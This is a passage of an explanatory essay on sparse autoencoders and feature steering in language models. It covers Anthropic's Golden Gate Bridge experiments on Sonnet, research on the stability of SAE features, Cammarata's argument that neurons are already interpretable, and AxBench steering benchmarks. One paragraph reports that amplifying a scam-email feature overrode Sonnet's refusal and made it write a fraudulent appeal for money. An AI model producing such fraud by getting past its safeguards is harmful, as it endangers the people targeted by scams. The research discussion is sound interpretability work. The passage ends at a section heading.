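The SAE could reconstruct this activation exactly by using A at 2.17 and B at 0.35, but the penalty would rise to 1.01, so using one feature and accepting a small error gives a lower total loss. With $\lambda$ = 0.05, the exact reconstruction would have a loss of only 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the best reconstruction that uses A alone. Whether the SAE uses one feature or two therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the researchers choose. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose it, because the loss only approximates the interpretability they want.

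The example also shows a flaw called shrinkage. A strength of 2 for A would be more accurate than 1.8, but it would raise the total loss from 0.85 to 0.89. Training therefore makes the SAE systematically underestimate the strength of active features. Templeton and colleagues believed this significantly harmed their SAEs.

Another problem is dead features, which are almost never active. A feature whose encoder output is always zero adds nothing to any reconstruction, so it receives no training signal and wastes a place in the dictionary.

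Feature splitting is harder to judge. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several more specific features with similar directions may replace a single one. Splitting can add useful detail, but it also makes the number of features depend partly on the size of the dictionary, so an SAE can't establish how many features a model has for a concept such as San Francisco.

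### From a one-layer model to Sonnet

Anthropic researchers first reported success with this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which studied a transformer with only one layer. They reported finding features for uppercase text, DNA sequences, surnames in citations and function arguments in Python code. Many of the features were easy to check because they corresponded to a definite set of tokens. For example, the researchers could calculate how much more likely Arabic tokens were when a feature for Arabic script was active. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model, or whether the features it found there would be as easy to check.

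Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on Sonnet's residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. They recorded the stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

| Features in dictionary | Dead features | Live features, roughly | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
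| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The rightmost column shows one feature in the smallest dictionary splitting into several in the larger ones. The two larger dictionaries also captured new concepts. Both had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, which is less than one in 100,000 of the features in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The features therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, which may affect the model's output.

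### How Anthropic labelled and checked the features

Nobody can read through millions of features, so Templeton and colleagues usually started from a concept. They gave Sonnet a prompt about it, noted which features were active, and filtered out those also active on unrelated prompts. For a given feature, they collected the texts that activated it most, and a Claude model often wrote a short description of what the texts had in common.

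To check their descriptions of four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 passages that activated each feature to different degrees. A passage scored 0 if it was irrelevant to the feature and 3 if the feature cleanly matched the highlighted text. Passages with strong activations scored high, and those with weak activations scored lower. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges.

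Templeton and colleagues had picked four features that were straightforward to interpret, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation for each and used it to predict activations on passages it had not seen. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features. Of the features tested for similarity to neurons, 82% had a correlation of at most 0.3 with every neuron in the preceding layers, so most were not just copies of neurons.

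These tests measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the latter hard to test without a fair sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in each language.

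The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the sparse autoencoder had been trained only on text. This is good evidence that the feature represents more than a string of letters. Other features responded to both concrete and abstract versions of a concept. One was active on code with security flaws, on discussions of such flaws, and on pictures of people bypassing security measures.

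Templeton and colleagues tested what activated one feature and concluded that it represents a broad range of coding errors, though probably not all of them. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled.

### Turning up the bridge

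Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet by clamping a feature, which means holding its strength at a fixed value $c$ regardless of the input. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error left over, replaced the feature's strength in the reconstruction with $c$, and added the error back unchanged. This amounts to

$$x'=x+(c-f_i)\,d_i$$

The later layers then run on $x'$ as usual. Keeping the error preserves the parts of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues made this change at every token in both the prompt and the answer.

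They expressed a clamp's strength as a multiple of the feature's highest value on the SAE's training data. In the two-dimensional example, if B's highest value were 3, clamping it to ten times that value would move the activation from (2, 0.3) to (−13, 26.3), about 15 times as far from zero. The change in Sonnet is probably proportionally smaller, since hundreds of features contribute to each activation, but such a clamp still puts the feature far outside its observed range.

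When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally replied that it had none because it was an AI. Anthropic reported that, with the bridge feature set to ten times its maximum activation, the model instead replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with this feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic also reported that, when asked for a love story, the model wrote one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked for names for a pet pelican. The model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it justified by the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Anyone can now run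 similar experiments on other models with Neuronpedia's *Steering* tool, which has a strength slider for each feature.

Some features had more specific effects. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the code-error feature to three times its maximum, Sonnet predicted that a correct addition function would produce an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet predicted that a function with a bug would return the correct output. Another feature represented addition. When they clamped it to five times its maximum, Sonnet described a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as returning the sum and gave the answer 3.

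One of the less benign features responded to scam emails. When a user asked for an email requesting money from someone, Sonnet normally refused because the request might be fraudulent. When Anthropic set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet wrote an urgent appeal for $1,000,000 that cited unforeseen circumstances and promised repayment with interest. The feature changed whether the model complied as well as what it wrote. Anthropic noted that users can't steer Claude's features this way, and that people with access to a model's weights already have much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

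### Causation at high and normal strength

The bridge experiment shows that adding this direction to Sonnet's activations causes it to write about the bridge. This effect was not guaranteed to match the feature's label, because Templeton and colleagues had labelled the feature by looking at texts in which it was active, then intervened in conversations where it was not. Few of the Gemma 2 features that Arad and colleagues tested had both a high input score and a high output score, so the bridge feature may be a favourable case.

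Anthropic went further and concluded that the features probably reflect how Sonnet itself represents the world and uses those representations. Clamping features to extreme values can't establish this alone, because it produces activations outside the model's normal distribution. A better test would be to switch off features that are active at their natural strength and see whether the answer changes.

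Templeton and colleagues tested which features helped Sonnet answer a multi-step question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five most influential features represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had strong effects, but those for California and Los Angeles did not.

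This is better evidence that the model uses these features, because the intervention only removes what the model had computed. It also shows that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its causal effect. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. However, Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. When they ran the same analysis on some other prompts, they found mostly features of the input or output, and no interesting steps in between.

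### Precision, side effects and missing features

Anthropic called the bridge intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. This is fair for the intervention itself, which alters one coordinate of the SAE's code, but the description doesn't fit the effect on the output. At this strength, the feature makes Sonnet talk about the bridge without giving the user control over when it does so. A user who wanted Sonnet to be more knowledgeable or enthusiastic about the bridge would not want it to bring the bridge into every answer, let alone lose track of its own identity.

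Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while related features are normally active together. But clamping a feature to about 100 times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as repeating one token forever. The useful range also differed between features, so researchers have to find it for each one.

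Some side effects of clamping a feature are hard to predict from its label. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between the racist abuse they could have expected from the label and condemning itself for that abuse.

Anthropic's researchers chose their steering examples to show that features have the expected effects, and did not systematically measure what else changed. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, a follow-up published in October 2024, describes these experiments as qualitative. *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports a steered model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy did not change significantly for steering factors between −5 and 5, and this range was mostly the same for all 29 features tested. This rules out one kind of damage within that range,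 but a model can answer medical questions correctly and still bring up the steered concept in unrelated conversations.

The study also did not establish that SAE features are the best way to steer. In seven cases where feature steering had worked, Templeton and colleagues also built a simpler steering vector. They took the average activation on one or two examples of the concept and subtracted the average on one or two unrelated examples. The simpler vector worked about as well in two cases and gave no useful results in the other five. They adjusted its strength by hand, and they acknowledge that with more examples it might match or beat the features. Later comparisons have generally been less favourable to SAE features.

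The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with a million live features is likely to include a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live features, some 80 times as many as the largest one had, to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

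The model may represent a concept even if no single feature is dedicated to it. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. When a concept does have its own feature, other features may also represent it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for famous landmarks. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent, and switching off one feature may not remove a concept.

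This seriously limits the use of features for safety, because a dictionary may contain a feature for scam emails but lack one for a rarer kind of fraud. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than Anthropic had used to train Sonnet.

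## Whether sparse features belong to the network or to the method

Anthropic concluded from its experiments on Sonnet that SAE features probably reflect how the model itself represents the world. The strongest version of this claim is that an SAE can recover a canonical set of units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) describes such a set as a unique and complete list of atomic features, which don't break down into simpler ones.

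If sparse features belonged to the network rather than to the method, training an SAE again on the same model would give the same features, and a larger dictionary would add to a smaller one without rearranging it. An untrained network would also not yield features that look meaningful. Researchers have tested all three predictions, and the results mostly count against this strong claim.

### Training the same dictionary twice

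An SAE's weights start out as random numbers, which are set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data and varied only the seed. In one test, they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features each on a feedforward network (a block of neurons) in Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They also found that features varied with the seed in other layers, and they saw this in three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

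The overlap depends on the SAE as well as the model. SAEs like those used on Sonnet, with a ReLU and a penalty on the total strength of the features, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. This was true even when Paulo and Belrose controlled for sparsity. The measured overlap also depends on how similar two features must be to count as the same one.

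Researchers can't detect this instability from an SAE's overall performance. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed at various layers and sparsity levels. This is compatible with the 30% figure because two dictionaries can perform equally well with different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

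*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defence so far. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare details of wording. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with known features and found that an SAE could recover the subspace a feature occupies (the set of directions it can use) without recovering the same individual directions each time.

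An invented colour wheel shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents hue as a point on a circle, in a plane within its activation space. With one seed, the SAE covers the plane with decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. With another seed, it uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees away from the nearest one in the other dictionary, so a comparison would probably find no shared features. But adding the features at 0 and 120 degrees gives

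(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87),

which is exactly the other dictionary's feature at 60 degrees. A user could make the same edit with either dictionary, using two features from one or a single feature from the other.

This defence supports treating the subspace, but not the individual feature, as the network's own unit. It also relies partly on average effects, and a rarely active feature will have a small average effect even if it matters a lot on the few texts where it appears. Instability confined to rare features could therefore still be a problem for someone looking for a rare kind of fraud.

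### Larger dictionaries don't converge on atoms

The single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary had eleven counterparts in the largest. This could mean that larger dictionaries come closer to a complete list of features. Leask tested this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a technique called stitching. Some of them improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it must have lacked information that they captured. Others could replace features in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly, so part of what the smaller SAE had learned did carry over to the larger one.

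To test whether the larger dictionary's features were atomic, Leask trained another SAE on their decoder directions instead of on the model's activations. This "meta-SAE" tries to express each direction as a sum of a few others. The larger dictionary's features were often combinations of features from a smaller one. Enlarging the dictionary had added these combinations as well as missing information.

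The sparsity penalty can favour compounds even when the network represents their parts separately. For example, a model might represent pictures that each show one shape, with three possible shapes and three possible colours. It gives each shape and each colour its own direction, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, so the activation for a red square is "red" plus "square". A dictionary of six features can represent every picture exactly, with two active features and a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination. The activation for a red square has length √2, so one feature can represent it with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the nine compounds, although by construction the network has only six features. The six would make better controls for turning a red square blue.

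The proof that SAEs recover the true features under extreme sparsity doesn't apply here, because every picture has both a colour and a shape. Many properties of real text and images also occur together, such as a text's language and its topic.

Leask accepts that SAEs may still be useful, and suggests either looking for canonical units in another way or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to control what a model generates, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many concepts the model has.

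### Features from a network that has learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a good control for interpretability methods. Researchers who trained SAEs on such transformers in 2025 still got interpretable features. They concluded that the usual aggregate scores often can't show whether an SAE has found anything the network learned.

One proposed explanation is that the input data already has the structure that SAEs are designed to detect, and a random network largely preserves it. Suppose an untrained model gives every token its own random vector. The word "Paris" is rare, so an SAE may well learn a direction that is active on "Paris" and hardly anything else. An automatic labeller would call it a feature for Paris and correctly predict where it is active in new texts. The label would be accurate, but the network would have no information connecting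 Paris with France.

The same researchers say that some features of trained models clearly arise from learned computation. Sonnet's code-error feature is a plausible case, since it responded to a misspelling only when the misspelling was in code. An SAE that merely picked out individual tokens would not produce such a feature. The random-network result therefore shows that a good label score is weak evidence of learned computation unless it is clearly higher than the score for an untrained network of the same design, but it doesn't show that all SAE features are artefacts. Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons from the same trained model, which doesn't test for that difference.

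Evidence from steering is less vulnerable to this objection. An untrained model produces gibberish, so turning up its "Paris" direction can't make it write about Paris. If turning up the direction in a trained model does make it write about Paris, the later layers must have learned to use that direction in some way, though neighbouring directions might work just as well.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

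These criticisms of SAEs do not rule out the hypothesis that motivated SAEs, that networks store features in superposition and so need untangling. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire rejects that hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks, and that researchers misread the evidence that had persuaded them otherwise. He had helped produce some of that evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

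Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. One of its neurons became a standard example of a polysemantic unit because it responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, but that the V is the underlying feature.

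InceptionV1's last layer seemed far worse than this, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

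That is a problem for the idea that networks use superposition whenever they have too few neurons. It conflicts less than it might seem with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, because the features in the basic version of those experiments occur independently and have nothing in common. A toy network with too few neurons therefore has no broader concept to represent instead, while a network trained on real images has many. The retrained network also shows that a messy last layer is avoidable, but it doesn't show that the original one was clean.

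*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found opposing evidence in the same classifier. SAEs trained on its early layers revealed additional curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more specific meanings. Cammarata could reply that the split parts are related, but the new detectors are harder to explain if individual neurons are the only units that matter.

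Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL as interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, he examined "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

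Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other mixtures came from poor tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding text. He then noticed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Arad and colleagues measured the same gap between what activates a feature and which outputs it promotes.

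### How far the audits can be trusted

For a sample of 500 neurons, the sampling error on a figure of 70% is only about plus or minus four percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one meaning. Cammarata says that the Qwen estimate depends on this and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and his associates, and the *Titanic* neuron activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. A strict auditor could count these as extra meanings. Counting poles separately also raises the figure, since a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles.

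In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi praises the work but points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The GPT-2 XL figures come closer because both audits examined the same weights. The rise to 70% must therefore come from better tools, better explanations or looser criteria, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributed. Raters who don't know the hypothesis could help separate them by applying one fixed standard to neurons, SAE features and the neurons of an untrained network.

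Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, similarly thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with, say, one for socks, and that nobody would learn this from either label.

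Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, includes two harsher criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so their praise is not entirely impartial. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic response, acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

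The technical paper that accompanies the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared in November 2026. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes one of the technical paper's tests, which keeps the most active neurons in each layer for each token and sets the rest to zero. In one mixture-of-experts model (which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token), keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%.

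inneratom-ai then asked how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, which favours Cammarata. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more. This doesn't test whether each neuron has one meaning. It does suggest that even a perfect list of labels would leave a researcher with a great many active neurons to follow at every token, which strengthens Nanda's point about combinations.

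### Unique units and useful controls

Everyone who opens the same model finds the same neurons, while SAE features depend on the seed, the dictionary size and the penalty. This doesn't make neurons better controls. In the two-unit portrait generator, the right-hand unit was well defined and tracked age exactly, but turning it up also faded the glasses. The two colour-wheel dictionaries have no features in common, yet they allow the same edits.

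Refuting superposition also wouldn't prove that neurons are the right units. The portrait generator had as many units as features, so it could represent them all without superposition, yet its left-hand unit was polysemantic and the useful control for age was a direction rather than a single unit.

Researchers also often apply the two approaches to different parts of a network. Cammarata's neurons sit inside the layers, whereas Anthropic trained Sonnet's SAEs on the residual stream, which has coordinates but no neurons of its own. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. Steering with either a neuron or an SAE feature therefore means adding a vector, so researchers can compare the two directly. They can't make this comparison in InceptionV1, however legible it is, because it classifies images and doesn't generate anything to control.

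Suppose a researcher increases the activation of the *Titanic* neuron while a language model writes a recipe. If Cammarata is right, any side effects should be related to the neuron's main meaning, such as mentions of other ships or steam engines. If the neuron instead takes part in several unrelated features through superposition, some side effects should be unrelated, perhaps legal language. Cammarata's account also implies that an SAE direction for the *Titanic* should have little advantage over the best neuron or a small group of neurons. Supporters of SAEs would expect the direction to add the ship with fewer side effects, because it can combine many neurons so that the effects they don't share cancel out.

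Cammarata's view of neurons complicates his side of the prediction. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he describes them as control flow, which often lets through or blocks the activity of a whole region of the network. Turning up such a neuron in the wrong context might do nothing, just as turning up the GAN's door units added no door to the sky. A failed edit would then be evidence that the neuron is a poor way to control the output, without proving that its label was wrong.

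A fair test would fix a list of concepts in advance and find several candidates for each: the best neuron, a small group of neurons, SAE features from different seeds and dictionary sizes, and random directions as a control. Researchers would adjust each candidate's strength until all of them produced the concept equally often, as Wu and colleagues did for face edits, and keep the activations within their normal range. Raters who didn't know which method they were judging would record what else had changed and whether it was related to the concept. If features from different seeds gave equally clean edits, the dictionaries would be useful but not unique.

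Even if SAE directions clearly outperformed the alternatives, that would not prove they belong to the network, since a method can construct a direction that controls the output well but that the model never uses by itself. To test whether a direction belongs to the network, researchers could tilt it slightly towards its neighbours, keep its length the same and measure the effect on the output. If the effect is strongest at the original direction, and SAEs trained with other seeds find the same peak, something in the network distinguishes that direction from its neighbours. If a range of directions works equally well, the choice among them came from the SAE.

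## AxBench: feature steering compared with prompting and simpler vectors

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, comes close to a fair test of steering. It tests many methods on the same concepts and language models, then scores the resulting text. SAE features scored poorly. Researchers have since narrowed the gap between SAEs and supervised methods, but prompting is still well ahead.

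### How AxBench scores a method

AxBench tests two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts come from the labels of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models, so every concept has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it. This may favor SAEs, but it can also hurt their results. If a label is wrong, the SAE steers with a feature for something else, while the supervised methods still learn from examples of the labeled concept.

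AxBench tests detection and steering separately. In the detection test, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Difference-in-means, the vector obtained by subtracting average activations, was among the best detectors, and SAEs were not competitive.

In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and the method has to bring in an unrelated concept, such as baseball. A judge model gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

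$$s=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

Suppose a researcher turns a baseball feature up so far that the model writes "baseball" over and over. The response might get 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 0 for fluency. The ordinary mean would be 0.67, but the harmonic mean is 0 because any zero score makes it 0. A readable poem that mentions baseball but only partly follows the instruction might get 2, 1 and 1, which gives 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A good poem that never mentions baseball also scores 0, so the overall score can't distinguish a method that does nothing from one that ruins the text.

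The lowest score above zero is 1, for a response with one point in each category, so an average of 0.19 means that only 10 to 19% of responses scored above zero.

For the larger model, Arad and colleagues list these AxBench results:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (supervised vector) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
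| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA trains the same kind of low-rank weight correction as the image sliders, while LoReFT trains a small correction to the activations. ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples. For the prompting baseline, a second language model writes a prompt telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers. *Steering LLMs?* argues that this comparison can seem unfair because developers trained Gemma to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help a user choose a method.

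### Subtracting two averages

Difference-in-means steering needs no second network. To make a vector for anger, a researcher

1. collects some prompts that contain anger and some that don't,
2. runs the model on all of them and records the activation at one layer, usually at one chosen token,
3. averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other,
4. divides the result by its length, so that strengths are comparable between concepts.

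If $\bar h_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{without}}$ are the two averages, the steering vector is

$$v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}\rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has two units. Two angry prompts give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), with average (5, 4). Two calm prompts give (1, 1) and (3, −1), with average (2, 0). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the steering vector (0.6, 0.8). Adding this vector at strength 5 moves an activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5).

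Averaging removes whatever varies in the same way in both groups, which includes the topic if the researcher has chosen the prompts well, but it keeps anything that accompanies the concept. If the angry prompts also contain more capital letters, the vector will include some of the model's representation of capitals, much as the classifier-based direction for grey hair in StyleGAN included wrinkles.

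*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering vectors varies a lot, which earlier papers had not studied. Models were also easier to steer towards outputs with certain properties, such as a particular answer position or choice of token. A vector might therefore work only when the prompt template has some accidental property, and might not correspond to the intended concept.

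Steering with an SAE feature also adds a vector, so the two methods differ mainly in where the vector comes from. An SAE finds its vectors without labels, but someone still has to work out which of its thousands of features to use.

### Selecting features by what they produce

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because of this choice. Researchers usually pick a feature by the texts that activate it, and such a feature may not produce the concept, as with the one that responded to "primary". (Image models show the same gap when researchers try to erase an object.)

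Arad and colleagues' input and output scores both rely on the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. They find these tokens by passing the direction straight to the model's final layer, which converts an activation into a value for every token. To compute the input score, they take the token that activates the feature most strongly in each of 20 to 100 sentences and check it against those 20.

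For the output score, they run the model with and without the feature amplified. Each time, they take the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank among all tokens and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with amplification minus $P$ without it. Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and amplification raises the leading token's probability from almost nothing to 0.6, putting it in first place. The output score is then about 0.6. Even at rank 2,560, the factor in brackets would be 0.99, so the score is close to the increase in probability. It takes one pass through the network per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

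Arad and colleagues first counted how many tokens from a feature's 20-token list appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text without filtering, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is somewhat circular, since the output score also depends on the same 20 tokens.

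AxBench provides a more independent test, because its judge looks for the labelled concept. Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
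| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three, compared with the published AxBench scores of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the improvement is 1.9 times at layer 20 and only 1.2 times at layer 31, where three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 did not come from filtering. They suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from the published ones because they sampled different instructions, or because the judge model is unstable. Either explanation is a reason not to read much into small differences on this benchmark.

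The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed the filter, whereas the published scores for other methods cover the whole list of concepts. The filter helps researchers identify which features to trust, but it doesn't supply a better feature for a concept whose feature fails. The claim that SAEs rival supervised methods therefore holds only for concepts whose features pass the filter.

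Steering with a feature that has a high output score can still produce words other than its top tokens. One feature's top tokens were all forms of "contact", and its input and output scores were both fairly high. Steering with it made the model write about "lenses" repeatedly, as though the word "contact" had just appeared in the text. Arad and colleagues found that, more generally, features with high input scores tended to promote words that often follow or accompany their top tokens.

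### Better labels, and more features at once

*Steering LLMs?* instead attributes the poor results to bad labels. It matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on many words in posts with that tag and few in other posts. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, the method kept the 50 best matches per site. It then chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

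On several sites, the resulting features scored about as well as LoRA did on AxBench, but below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is generous to the features, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher with the tags than with AxBench's concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher with them too.

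Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Arad and colleagues that what activates a feature is a poor guide to how well it steers. The two studies may disagree because they measured activation differently. Arad and colleagues looked at the single tokens that activate a feature most, while *Steering LLMs?* used the share of a post on which the feature was active. A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball may well be more involved in writing about baseball than one that activates on the word itself, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

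The paper also gives reasons to doubt the judge model, which scored some texts 0 for the intended concept even though they matched it. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, though there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested steering with several SAE features at once, ranking them in different ways and using the top $k$. Steering did not improve steadily as $k$ grew under any of the ranking methods. Beyond some point, features with little effect, or with the opposite effect, outweighed the useful ones.

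### Reconstruction and lost abilities

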